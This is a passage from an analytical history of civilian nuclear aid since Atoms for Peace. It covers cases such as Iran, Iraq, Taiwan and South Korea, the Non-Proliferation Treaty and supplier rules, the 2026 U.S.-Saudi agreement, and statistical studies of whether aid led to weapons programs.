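The strikes did end most inspections. Before them, inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and in November it canceled an agreement to resume inspections. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026. In June 2026 the United States and Iran reached an initial deal that called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). But about six months after the February attacks, the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026) reported that fighting had resumed, with no talks to end it.

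By November mediators were again trying to settle a dispute over the stockpile but had made no headway, according to webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). The IAEA still did not know where the uranium was. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported that its inspectors had been able to visit only the Russian-built Bushehr power plant during the previous quarter. They also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared on June 12, 2025. They had planned to inspect it on June 13, the day the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran maintains that it is not developing nuclear weapons.

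The United States supplied Iran's first reactor and some of its early training, while its centrifuge technology came from Europe through Pakistan. American aid made Iran's later program easier to start and, for a time, to justify.

### Iraq's plan to use reactor fuel

Iraq came closest to taking bomb material directly from civilian aid, though not from American aid. After its 1958 revolution it turned to the Soviet Union, which supplied a research reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The reactor started up in 1967 and later ran at 5 megawatts on fuel enriched to 80%. In the 1970s France sold Iraq two more reactors, a small one and the 40-megawatt Osirak, with fuel enriched to 93%. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the reactors and their fuel were under IAEA safeguards.

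Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it had run, as IDSA's *The Israel–Iran War and the Nuclear Factor* notes. A reactor of that size could have made a significant quantity of plutonium in a year if its operators had secretly placed uranium around the core, but French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been there to see it. After the bombing, Iraq put more effort into secret enrichment. One of its methods, which American engineers had used during the Second World War, separated isotopes with large magnets. Iraqi scientists could study it in declassified American papers.

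In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, and its leaders expected a war. They could not wait for the enrichment plants, so they ordered a crash program to make one bomb from the fuel for the Soviet and French reactors. The fuel contained roughly 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, some of it unused. Engineers planned to dissolve the fuel, recover the uranium and enrich part of it further in a small set of centrifuges. They aimed to finish by April 1991.

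IAEA inspectors came about every six months, so a fully prepared state could have taken the fuel and made bomb parts between visits. Iraq was much less prepared, because its engineers had not finished a bomb design or the equipment to recover the uranium. Inspectors found the fuel in place in November 1990. American aircraft bombed Tuwaitha in January 1991, and after the war the IAEA accounted for the fuel and sent it to Russia.

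Iraq is the clearest example of why exporting highly enriched reactor fuel was dangerous, because its own enrichment plants had produced nothing comparable by 1990.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan bought a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor from Canada in 1969. It had the same basic design and power as India's Cirus, so it could make about as much plutonium. Taiwan already had a small American research reactor, but it was of little use for weapons. Unlike Cirus, Taiwan's Canadian reactor was under IAEA safeguards when it started up in 1973. Canada had by then broken off diplomatic relations with Taiwan to recognize the government in Beijing, so the United States had to do most of the persuading to keep Taiwan from making weapons.

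Taiwanese scientists had begun planning a weapons program after China's 1964 test, and in the 1970s they built a small reprocessing laboratory. American officials made Taiwan dismantle it in 1977 and promise not to reprocess fuel. Some of the work resumed in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the institute that ran the reactor, left for the United States with information about the weapons work. He had earned his doctorate in Tennessee and had been informing the CIA. Within months the United States forced Taiwan to shut the reactor for good.

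South Korea started later and made less progress. President Park Chung-hee began a weapons program in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops. His scientists had small American research reactors, which made very little plutonium. They tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France and a heavy-water research reactor from Canada. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Canada became unwilling to sell the reactor. American officials threatened to withhold financing for a South Korean power reactor and warned that the alliance was at risk. Park canceled the French plant in early 1976.

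American pressure worked because both governments depended on the United States for military protection or weapons, and for civilian reactors and fuel. India depended much less on the United States. Pakistan was willing to lose American aid, and Israel had its French reactor before American officials knew much about it. Civilian nuclear trade added to the pressure, but would have had less effect without the military relationship.

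Safeguards deserve less credit for the outcomes in Taiwan and South Korea than the Arms Control Association gives them. It presents both, along with Argentina and Brazil, as successes for the inspections and norms that began with Atoms for Peace. But in Taiwan the United States depended heavily on an informer, and in South Korea it acted before France had delivered the plant. Safeguards also missed some later work. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had separated less than a gram of plutonium in 1982, using uranium they had placed in an American-supplied reactor. Iranian scientists did much the same a few years later, but South Korea, unlike Iran, did not go on to build enrichment plants.

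Argentina and Brazil also began with research reactors of American design and later built enrichment plants without international inspections. Neither made a bomb. In 1991, with civilian governments in power, they agreed to inspect each other's facilities and to admit IAEA inspectors.

### Recipients that never sought weapons

Most countries that signed agreements with the United States in the 1950s never had a weapons program. Denmark bought two American research reactors, used them for science, and decided in 1985 not to build nuclear power plants. Thailand, the Philippines, Colombia, Venezuela, Greece and Portugal also received American reactors. Some of these reactors did useful work, including making isotopes for hospitals. Others rarely ran, as American officials had feared when they were awarding grants.

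These countries had access to much the same equipment and courses as Israel and Pakistan. Most had either a powerful ally or no enemy that seemed to justify building a bomb, and a small pool reactor did little to change that. Their experience suggests that the standard package did not by itself make governments want weapons. It is weaker evidence that the package was harmless, since a later government with different aims could inherit the reactor and the trained staff, as happened in Iran.

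Nuclear material could be stolen even where no government wanted a bomb. The Belgian Congo received a small American reactor in 1959, ten years after Belgium's foreign minister asked for one. Thieves took two fuel rods from it in the 1970s, and Italian police recovered one from a criminal gang in 1998. Each rod held less than 40 grams of uranium-235 at an enrichment below 20%, so a significant quantity would have required about 2,000 rods.

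In March 1975, American specialists removed US-supplied fuel from a small reactor at Da Lat, South Vietnam, days before North Vietnamese troops captured the city. The building and some of the trained staff remained, and Vietnam restarted the reactor in the 1980s with Soviet fuel.

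## Tightening the rules, from the Non-Proliferation Treaty to today

Most 1950s agreements covered only what the supplier had delivered. From the late 1960s, suppliers tried to extend their control to all of a customer's nuclear activities, sometimes years after the original sale.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature on July 1, 1968, and took effect in March 1970. The treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify.

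All other members promise never to make or acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices," so they cannot test a device and call it peaceful. They also accept IAEA inspection of all the nuclear material in their civilian programs, including material in plants they built themselves, an arrangement that became known as full-scope safeguards. In return, the treaty recognizes their right to civilian nuclear technology and commits members that have the technology to share it. The five weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline and does not require them to admit inspectors.

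Eisenhower's 1953 speech at most implied an exchange of civilian nuclear help for a promise not to build weapons, since he never asked the countries receiving reactors to renounce the bomb. Nuclear Engineering International nevertheless traces the exchange to that speech.

India refused to sign because the treaty let five countries keep their weapons and gave India no protection against China. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out, and none of the three has joined since. South Africa joined in 1991, after dismantling its bombs, and France and China joined in 1992. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty allows a member to leave with three months' notice, so a government can build up a civilian program as a member and then withdraw.

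The treaty also let suppliers sell to countries outside it, provided the IAEA inspected the exported items and the material used in them. India could therefore buy a power reactor under IAEA inspection while it ran Cirus and the Trombay separation plant without inspectors.

### New export rules after India's test

When India tested its device in May 1974, suppliers that belonged to the treaty were already drawing up a list of exports that should require inspections. They published it that September. But France, which was not a member of the treaty, was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology along with power reactors.

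The United States brought France, West Germany, Britain, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union together in London that year, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By 1978 the group had 15 members and had published common guidelines. A buyer had to rule out nuclear explosives of any kind and accept IAEA inspection of everything on a list that included reactors, fuel, heavy water and reprocessing equipment. If it used a supplier's technology to build its own enrichment or reprocessing plant, it had to accept inspection of that plant too. This rule would probably have covered the plant India built at Trombay from an American company's plans.

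The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not agree to demand full-scope safeguards until 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret program. That year they also adopted a second list for equipment with ordinary industrial uses, such as precision machine tools, which Iraq had bought openly. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government enforces them through its own export laws.

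The US Congress had acted much sooner. It passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act by 411 votes to 0 in the House and 88 to 3 in the Senate, and President Jimmy Carter signed it on March 10, 1978. New agreements with countries that did not have nuclear weapons had to include:

- full-scope safeguards;
- American consent before the country reprocessed American fuel or passed it to anyone else;
- an American right to demand the return of material and equipment if the country exploded a nuclear device or broke its safeguards agreement.

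The Act also required the president to renegotiate agreements already in force, and it gave existing customers about two years to accept full-scope safeguards or lose American exports.

Euratom objected to giving the United States a veto over European reprocessing. American presidents did not want to stop trade with their allies, so they granted Euratom a waiver every year until a new agreement took effect in 1996. Canada got quicker results by cutting off uranium to Western Europe and Japan in 1977. It resumed shipments after they accepted its new conditions.

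In exchange for the stricter terms, Congress promised a reliable supply of fuel to countries that followed the rules. It asked the president to propose an international stockpile of low-enriched uranium, enough to generate up to 100,000 megawatts of electricity for a year. That stockpile was never created, and the IAEA did not open its own fuel bank, in Kazakhstan, until 2019.

### The dispute over Tarapur's fuel

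The Act's hardest test was the Tarapur power station, which American companies had built near Bombay. Under the 1963 agreement, the United States would supply all the plant's enriched uranium for 30 years, and India would buy it from nobody else. India accepted inspections at Tarapur but had never agreed to them anywhere else. Its government argued that Congress could not rewrite the contract.

In April 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over export licensing from the AEC, split 2–2 on a shipment of 7.6 tons of fuel to India. Carter overruled it. In May 1980 the commissioners unanimously rejected two more shipments, totaling 38 tons, and Carter overruled them again. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan five months earlier, and he wanted good relations with India. The House voted 298 to 98 to stop the sale, but both chambers had to object to block it, and the Senate voted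 48 to 46 to let it go ahead.

Indian officials said that if the United States broke the agreement, India would be free to end inspections at Tarapur and reprocess the used fuel, which contained plutonium. A cutoff could therefore have left more plutonium outside safeguards than before.

In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France, which was not bound by the American law, would supply the fuel and that India would continue to accept inspections. The United States had also held up spare parts, but in 1983, after reports of radiation hazards at the plant, it agreed to help India get them. It neither took back the used fuel nor approved reprocessing, so the fuel accumulated at Tarapur.

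By the time the agreement expired in 1993, France had adopted full-scope safeguards as a condition of its exports, and it stopped deliveries. China then supplied fuel. In 2001 Russia shipped more, over the objections of most other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

In the end the United States kept the inspections it already had at Tarapur and gained none at Cirus or Trombay. Indian officials concluded that an American supply contract could change with American politics, which strengthened the case for the self-reliance Bhabha had wanted.

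### Converting reactors and recovering fuel

In 1958 the AEC allowed 90% enriched fuel for research reactors abroad, partly because manufacturers found it hard to make good fuel at 20% enrichment. The Department of Energy returned to that problem in 1978, when it began a program to convert research reactors to uranium enriched to less than 20%.

The difficulty is fitting enough uranium-235 into the same space. Suppose a powerful reactor uses 93% enriched fuel with 1.5 grams of uranium per cubic centimeter. At just under 20% enrichment, the fuel must contain 4.7 times as much uranium to hold the same amount of uranium-235. The reactor also needs about a fifth more uranium-235, because the added uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, which brings the total to about 8.5 grams of uranium per cubic centimeter. The densest fuel that American regulators had approved by the late 1980s held 4.8 grams. This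 was enough for many low-power reactors, whose original fuel contained much less uranium, but not for the most powerful ones.

Denser fuels use an alloy of uranium and molybdenum. Engineers have to show that the fuel will not swell or crack under intense radiation, then find a company that can manufacture it and persuade regulators to license it. The National Nuclear Security Administration runs the program within the Department of Energy. Its *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) describes a decade of work on one small facility at Kyoto University. A South Korean institute made the alloy powder and a French company turned it into fuel.

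Technical problems explain only part of the delay. Operators also had little reason to accept a shutdown, and possibly a weaker supply of neutrons, to solve someone else's security problem. The United States made matters worse by letting its policy of taking back used highly enriched fuel lapse in 1988 and not fully resuming it until 1996. Some operators had converted their reactors on the understanding that the United States would take back their old fuel. Germany built a new research reactor near Munich that used highly enriched uranium, despite American objections, and got the fuel elsewhere.

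By the end of September 2025, the program had converted or confirmed the shutdown of 111 research reactors and isotope plants, according to *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the Department of Energy's budget request for 2027. Many of these closed without being converted. The American Nuclear Society's *The ongoing effort to convert the world’s research reactors* gives an earlier count of 71 conversions and 31 shutdowns.

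Totals for recovered uranium depend on what they include. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors* reports that almost 3.5 tonnes have been removed from reactor sites with the IAEA's support. A broader American tally had passed 7 tonnes by the early 2020s, but it also includes plutonium and material that other countries disposed of themselves. Subtracting either figure from the roughly 36 tons that the United States and the Soviet Union exported would not show how much remains, because reactors consumed some of that uranium.

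#### What remains in 2026

The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) cites a government count in which 88 of 200 reactors had been converted or closed. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the same review found that 74 civilian research reactors still used highly enriched uranium or planned to. The American program has added at most 23 facilities to its count since then, so about 50 of those 74 reactors probably still use highly enriched uranium, unless others have closed without being counted.

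The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) counted 32 of them in Russia, more than 40% of the world's civilian total. Russia helped convert Soviet-supplied reactors abroad and took back their fuel, but had no official policy of reducing its own use.

The United States has not finished converting its own reactors either. In 2009 officials expected to complete the conversions by 2018. Physics Today later reported targets of 2026 to 2032 for the American reactors and 2035 for two European reactors that use American uranium. In June 2026 regulators were still discussing how to qualify the new fuel for reactors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Missouri and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion* (2026).

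Recovering fuel can also depend on politics. Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026) reports that in 2026 American specialists removed 13.5 kilograms of uranium from a Venezuelan research reactor shut since the early 1990s. The operation took only months and came after the United States had ousted and arrested Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Department of Energy also plans to send mobile equipment to Norway to dilute the country's remaining highly enriched uranium there.

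### What suppliers could not take back

Fuel was the easiest thing to take back, because inspectors could count it and the early agreements often required its return. Even so, recovering it took decades and needed the holder's consent.

Suppliers could also cut off new fuel, heavy water and spare parts, but this hurt a customer only until it found replacements. After the 1974 test, Canada stopped helping India with a partly built power reactor in Rajasthan. Indian engineers finished it in 1981 and then built more reactors based on the Canadian design. By 2008, reactors of this type made up 15 of India's 17 power reactors. The cutoff deprived India of years of electricity, but it also forced Indian industry to learn how to make the parts.

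Nobody could take back the nuclear knowledge that had already spread. North Korea made the plutonium for its bombs in a reactor it built itself, modeled on Britain's Calder Hall reactors, whose design British engineers had described publicly in the 1950s. Trained people were just as hard to control. The Department of Energy now helps countries dismantle sensitive equipment at closing research reactors so that nobody can sell or divert it, but the staff keep their skills.

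### India's exemption

In July 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to seek full civilian nuclear trade with India, which still rejected the treaty and full-scope safeguards. In 2006 Congress changed American law to allow such trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, granted India an exemption on September 6, 2008, after the United States lobbied hard to win over reluctant members such as Austria, Ireland and New Zealand.

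India agreed to put 14 of its 22 existing or planned power reactors under permanent IAEA inspection. It also promised to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests and to shut the Cirus reactor. Supporters argued that denying India nuclear technology for 30 years had not disarmed it, that India had not sold its technology to others as Pakistan had, and that India would help balance China. Inspecting 14 reactors was better than inspecting only the few India already allowed.

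Critics replied that India was getting the treaty's civilian benefits without giving up the bomb. India mined too little uranium for both power and weapons, and critics worried that imported fuel for the inspected reactors would free domestic uranium for the other eight. A typical Indian power reactor of the time produced about 750 megawatts of heat. If its operators changed the fuel early enough, it could make up to about 225 kilograms of plutonium in 300 days, almost 20 times as much as Cirus. The agreement left India free to use the eight uninspected reactors this way.

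The exemption weakened the group's authority. China soon agreed to sell Pakistan two more reactors, saying that an older contract covered them. American companies gained little for years, partly because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident.

### Reactor exports and the Saudi agreement

The United States is again promoting reactor exports. An executive order that President Donald Trump signed in May 2025 calls for more agreements for cooperation, and PBS News reports that the administration wants 20 nuclear business deals worldwide. The Department of Energy's 2027 budget request includes money to speed up export approvals and to remove bomb material from abroad.

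The most disputed agreement is with Saudi Arabia, whose crown prince has said the kingdom would build a bomb if Iran did. The two governments signed it in July 2026. It would last 30 years and largely shut out foreign competitors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Since 2009, when the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in return for American nuclear cooperation, many in Congress have treated those terms as the "gold standard." They have also wanted partners to accept the Additional Protocol, a 1997 agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and access to more sites. The U.S.-Saudi agreement requires neither. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) finds that the American inspections offered instead appear to cover only sites where the two countries work together, and that two letters on carrying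 out the agreement are classified.

*Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the two governments will spend two years studying whether enrichment makes commercial sense in Saudi Arabia. If it does, American companies might build and run a plant there, to keep the technology from Saudi engineers. The United States has never before supplied enrichment technology under such an agreement. If the study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could reportedly pursue it alone or with another country after 10 years.

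The agreement could allow uranium enrichment up to 20%, far more than ordinary power reactors need. Reaching that level takes most of the work required to produce weapons-grade uranium. Some newer reactor designs use fuel just below 20%, but Saudi Arabia has no such reactors.

The Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises American jobs and "the highest standards" of nonproliferation. The administration's better argument is that Saudi Arabia could otherwise buy reactors from China or Russia, leaving the United States with less influence. American officials used the same reasoning in the 1950s. This time, the Emirates may give up their restraint, because their agreement lets them ask for new terms if the United States gives a neighbor better ones.

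Trump sent the agreement to Congress on August 24. He has said it depends on Saudi Arabia recognizing Israel, though the text contains no such condition. Under current law, the agreement takes effect after a 90-day review unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it, which the president can veto. *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (Zengerle, 2026) reported on December 1 that two Democratic senators expected a vote within days but were unlikely to win. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicted that the agreement would take effect later that month, though the new Democratic majorities in Congress could make it harder to carry out.

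## Whether civilian nuclear aid caused weapons programs

Fifty years after Eisenhower's speech, even sympathetic historians accepted that Atoms for Peace had helped some countries toward the bomb. Leonard Weiss, a former Senate aide who had helped write the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2003 that the program had accelerated proliferation, in the sense that it had given some countries more advanced arsenals than they would otherwise have had. He thought this had been clear "for some time."

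Peter Lavoy, writing for the Arms Control Association, called the view that Atoms for Peace aided weapons programs "correct but somewhat incomplete." He agreed that Israel, India and Pakistan had put American aid to military use, but he also credited Atoms for Peace with the IAEA, the idea of safeguards, and the norm that countries should not acquire nuclear weapons. He saw the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a refined version of Eisenhower's policy. Despite dire forecasts in the 1950s and 1960s, the number of nuclear-armed countries has stayed below ten.

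Both could be right, because the same policy might have made a bomb easier to get for a few determined governments and harder for many others. The IAEA Bulletin (2003) argued that continued secrecy would not have stopped nuclear knowledge from spreading, and that without Atoms for Peace the norms would probably never have developed. The first point fits the years before 1953, when France and Norway built reactors without American help. The second is harder to accept in full, because the agency was praising the policy that created it, and American officials had already proposed international control in 1946. There would also have been fewer reactors to inspect if the United States had exported fewer.

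Assessments of the program also depend on the period considered. Nuclear Engineering International observes that only France, China and Israel acquired nuclear weapons between 1953 and 1974, so the program at first looked like a success. But India's test came 19 years after Canada agreed to supply the Cirus reactor, and Pakistan's came 33 years after its American reactor started up.

Sokolski (2024) goes further than Weiss, writing in *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace* that France, Russia, Britain and India made bombs with power plants they called peaceful, and that eight other countries tried to. Much of this list has little to do with American aid. The Soviet Union and Britain had bombs before Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, and South Africa, one of the eight, enriched the uranium for its bombs in its own plant. The list also omits countries that received reactors and did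 not seek bombs.

### A count of the recipients

The table sorts an incomplete list of 29 countries that received American research reactors or, in Argentina's case, built one to an American design. The classification comes from the political scientist Christopher Way. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) also uses his data. Way counts a country as seeking weapons once it takes an important step, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology that has no other use.

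| Outcome | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Built nuclear weapons | Israel, Pakistan, South Africa | 3 |
| Sought weapons but is not known to have built any | Argentina, Brazil, Iran, South Korea, Taiwan | 5 |
| Did not seek weapons by this definition | Austria, Belgian Congo, Colombia, Denmark, Finland, Greece, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Netherlands, Philippines, Portugal, South Vietnam, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Thailand, Turkey, Venezuela, West Germany | 21 |

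Some of these classifications are debatable. Sweden and Switzerland seriously considered building a bomb, and scholars disagree about whether Argentina ever wanted one.

Of the 29 countries that received an American research reactor, 21 never had a weapons program, so a reactor did not usually lead to one. The other eight make up 28% of recipients. Way lists 17 countries that sought weapons between 1954 and 2009. The nine that are not in the table came from roughly 130 other countries, or about 7%. On this crude comparison, recipients were four times as likely to seek a bomb.

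That does not mean the reactors were the reason. Israel had arranged for the Dimona reactor before its American one started up, and none of the three countries that built bombs got the material for them from its American reactor. The table also counts the Belgian Congo's tiny reactor the same as South Africa's 20-megawatt one, and it omits India, which received American heavy water and training but no American research reactor.

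### Fuhrmann's study and the selection problem

A fairer comparison would consider each country's circumstances and more kinds of aid. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) assembled more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving civilian aid were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed at them, especially if they faced a security threat. The pattern held even when the aid was scientific training or research reactors, which made up most of Atoms for Peace.

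Fuhrmann, in *Atomic Assistance* (2012), also examined nuclear power agreements separately and found that they too were associated with a higher likelihood of seeking weapons. But Miller points out that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data, including Ireland and New Zealand, signed such agreements and had not begun building a power reactor by 2003. An agreement may therefore be as much a sign of a government's ambitions as of the help it received.

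The deeper difficulty is that the countries that received aid already differed from those that did not. A government that wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training. Sweden, for example, began its nuclear energy program in the late 1940s partly to lay the groundwork for weapons.

An invented example shows how comparing aid recipients with other countries can mislead. Suppose 20 out of 100 countries want a bomb, and half of those 20 will start a weapons program whether or not they get aid. Sixteen of the 20 ask for and receive civilian aid, as do 20 of the 80 countries with no interest in weapons. Eight of the 36 recipients start weapons programs (22%), compared with two of the 64 other countries (3%). Recipients are about seven times as likely to start a weapons program, although the aid has no effect.

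Suppliers also choose which countries to help. In separate research on the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that suppliers favored their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies favored other democracies. These preferences can distort the results in either direction. An enemy's enemy probably faces a threat that would make it want a bomb anyway, which makes aid look more dangerous than it is. Aid to allies can look safer than it is, because an ally may already have a nuclear-armed protector and less need for a bomb.

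Fuhrmann considers security threats in his analysis and adds short histories of the Indian and Pakistani programs. Unlike a correlation, a history can show whether the aid came before the weapons program. But no data set records what a government privately intended when it signed an agreement.

### Kroenig on enrichment and reprocessing aid

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, examined a much narrower category that he calls "sensitive" aid. It consists of help designing or building a bomb, large amounts of weapons-grade material, and help building enrichment or reprocessing plants that could make such material. He found 12 recipients between 1945 and 2000. Three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, were among the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons in that period. The others were Algeria, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Japan, Libya, North Korea and Taiwan, and of these only North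 Korea has since built a bomb.

Kroenig estimated the risk that a country without nuclear weapons would acquire them in a given year. Using data on 156 countries, and controlling for wealth, industry, rivals, alliances and type of government, he found that sensitive aid made the risk about eight times as high (a 711% increase). Among the 18 countries with weapons programs, it made the risk more than four times as high (a 338% increase).

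These figures describe increases from a very low starting risk. At most nine countries acquired the bomb in 5,901 country-years (one country observed for one year), or about 0.15% per country each year. Eight times that is a little over 1%. Domestic industry mattered more than foreign aid. Countries that made steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about 30 times the risk of less industrialized ones.

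Kroenig's data show how large the selection problem is. Countries that had received sensitive aid were in a long-running rivalry 76% of the time, compared with 27% for other countries. They were above his industrial threshold 75% of the time, compared with 23%.

He dealt with this by matching each year in which a country had received sensitive aid to the most similar case without it and comparing the two. After matching, the shares with a rival were nearly equal, at 77% and 74%, and the estimated increase in risk from aid grew to more than 1,200%.

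Matching can only balance what a researcher has measured, and Kroenig could not measure how badly a government wanted a bomb. His figure for countries that already had weapons programs is more convincing, since all of them wanted a bomb to some degree. But suppliers still chose which of those countries to help. France knew that Dimona was for weapons, and it deliberately helped Israel rather than another country. The result also depends on only three successes, although it held when Kroenig removed each of those countries in turn.

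His study reveals less about Atoms for Peace than its results suggest. He deliberately left out research reactors, power reactors and scientific exchanges. The suppliers on his list are the Soviet Union, France, Italy, Germany, China and Pakistan, not the United States. He also left India off the list of recipients, although it bought an American company's plans and adapted them for its separation plant at Trombay. Counting that sale would add an American case and a fourth country that went on to acquire the bomb.

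In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own technical aid. According to Miller's summary of the research, countries were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons if the agency had helped them with the nuclear fuel cycle, the series of steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel. This result complicates Lavoy's defense of Atoms for Peace, since the agency he credits with restraining proliferation may also have contributed to it. But the selection problem is especially serious here, because governments decide which projects to request from the IAEA, and one planning a bomb would have more use for help with uranium than with crops or medicine.

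### Miller on nuclear power

Miller asked whether countries that built nuclear power stations were more likely to seek weapons. He used Way's classifications for the years from 1954 to 2000. The answer changes with the definition of a nuclear power program:

| Definition | Yearly chance of starting a weapons program, with a power program | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% |
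| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |

The 0.51% represents about four weapons programs in 780 country-years. One is the Iranian program, which began during the war with Iraq, when work on Iran's power reactor had stopped. Leaving Iran out turned a borderline result into one that chance could easily explain.

When Miller included reactors under construction and adjusted for countries' wealth and industry, a power program raised the odds of starting a weapons program in a given year by 40%. Industrial capacity raised them about sevenfold. In seven of his nine versions of the analysis, countries with power programs were less likely to seek weapons, but the difference was never statistically significant.

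The lack of a significant result does not prove that power programs had no effect. Power programs and weapons programs are both rare, so a moderate effect in either direction could go undetected. Miller acknowledges this but argues that a large effect, of the kind many analysts expected, would have been easier to see.

He compared whether a country had a power program in one year with whether it started a weapons program the next, so that reactors ordered after a weapons program began would not count as its cause. This does not help if a government started a power program several years earlier because it already wanted a bomb. He also avoided adjusting for anything a power program might produce, such as trained nuclear engineers. If power programs lead to weapons programs by training engineers, comparing only countries with equal numbers of engineers would hide the effect.

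Having a nuclear power program made little difference to whether a country seeking nuclear weapons acquired them. Of the 17 countries that sought them from 1954 on, four of the nine with power programs succeeded (44%), as did three of the eight without (38%). North Korea is counted among those without because it never had a working power program, but it briefly had power reactors under construction. Counting it among those with programs widens the gap to 50% versus 29%.

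Miller left out research reactors because many countries that had them never built power stations. He also thought it would be almost circular to ask whether nuclear know-how in general helps a country build a bomb. His results are therefore compatible with Fuhrmann's, since training and research agreements might raise the risk of a weapons program even if power stations add little to it. Fuhrmann's study is closer than Miller's to the Atoms for Peace of the 1950s, but it is also more open to the objection that ambitious governments sign more agreements.

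### Whether aid made governments want the bomb

There is little evidence that aid created the wish for a bomb. Only five of the 17 countries that sought weapons had started building a power reactor beforehand, and only Argentina had one running. Miller also lists 28 countries that started or inherited power programs and never sought weapons, including some in dangerous positions, such as Finland and Japan.

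Research aid came earlier than power reactors and may have had more influence. The Arms Control Association traces interest in nuclear research in Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan to the American campaign, and all three countries later sought weapons. One possible reason, suggested by the political scientist Scott Sagan, is that a nuclear program creates an organization whose leaders may push for a bomb to gain money and prestige. Homi Bhabha in India is a good example, though his ambitions predated American aid.

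Governments usually decided to seek weapons after facing a threat, as in Taiwan and South Korea. Civilian aid seems to have mattered mainly because it gave advocates of the bomb a laboratory, a staff and a believable estimate of the cost. Lavoy faults American officials for focusing on the scientific and commercial benefits of their exports and paying too little attention to recipients' fears.

### Whether aid shortened the route

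The evidence that aid sped up weapons programs is stronger. Kroenig describes how foreign help saves time by providing a working design and technicians who have already made the early mistakes elsewhere. Inexperienced engineers struggle to control centrifuges spinning at around 300 meters per second. When China supplied enrichment technology to Pakistan in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was working. Iraq, with much less help, tried several enrichment methods between 1981 and 1991 and failed with most of them.

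Other researchers doubt that aid is always so useful. Alexander Montgomery argues that a country without practical experience will still struggle with imported technology, and that some aid slows a program down. Scott Kemp has shown that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build and run centrifuges by itself, and that most countries that developed them independently did so without being caught. If Kemp is right, denying aid delays a weapons program less than it did when building a bomb required a large reactor or an enormous enrichment plant.

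Kroenig's comparison of Israel and Egypt also has a weakness. He contrasts Israel, which had French help and built a bomb within a decade, with Egypt, which asked the Soviet Union and China for help, was refused, and never built one. But he also lists France as helping Egypt with reprocessing in 1980. By then Egypt had less reason to want a bomb because it had made peace with Israel the year before.

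Weiss's claim is strongest if it means that aid sped up weapons programs. How much time a country saved depended heavily on what it received. A complete reprocessing plant or a tested bomb design could save years, while a 5-megawatt pool reactor mostly provided training. The United States usually supplied the second kind of help. Canada's reactor sped up India's program more than American aid did.

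### Aid as leverage

A country that relies on foreign nuclear supplies can lose them, and American officials saw this early. A National Security Council report in December 1957 argued that American leadership in civilian nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards.

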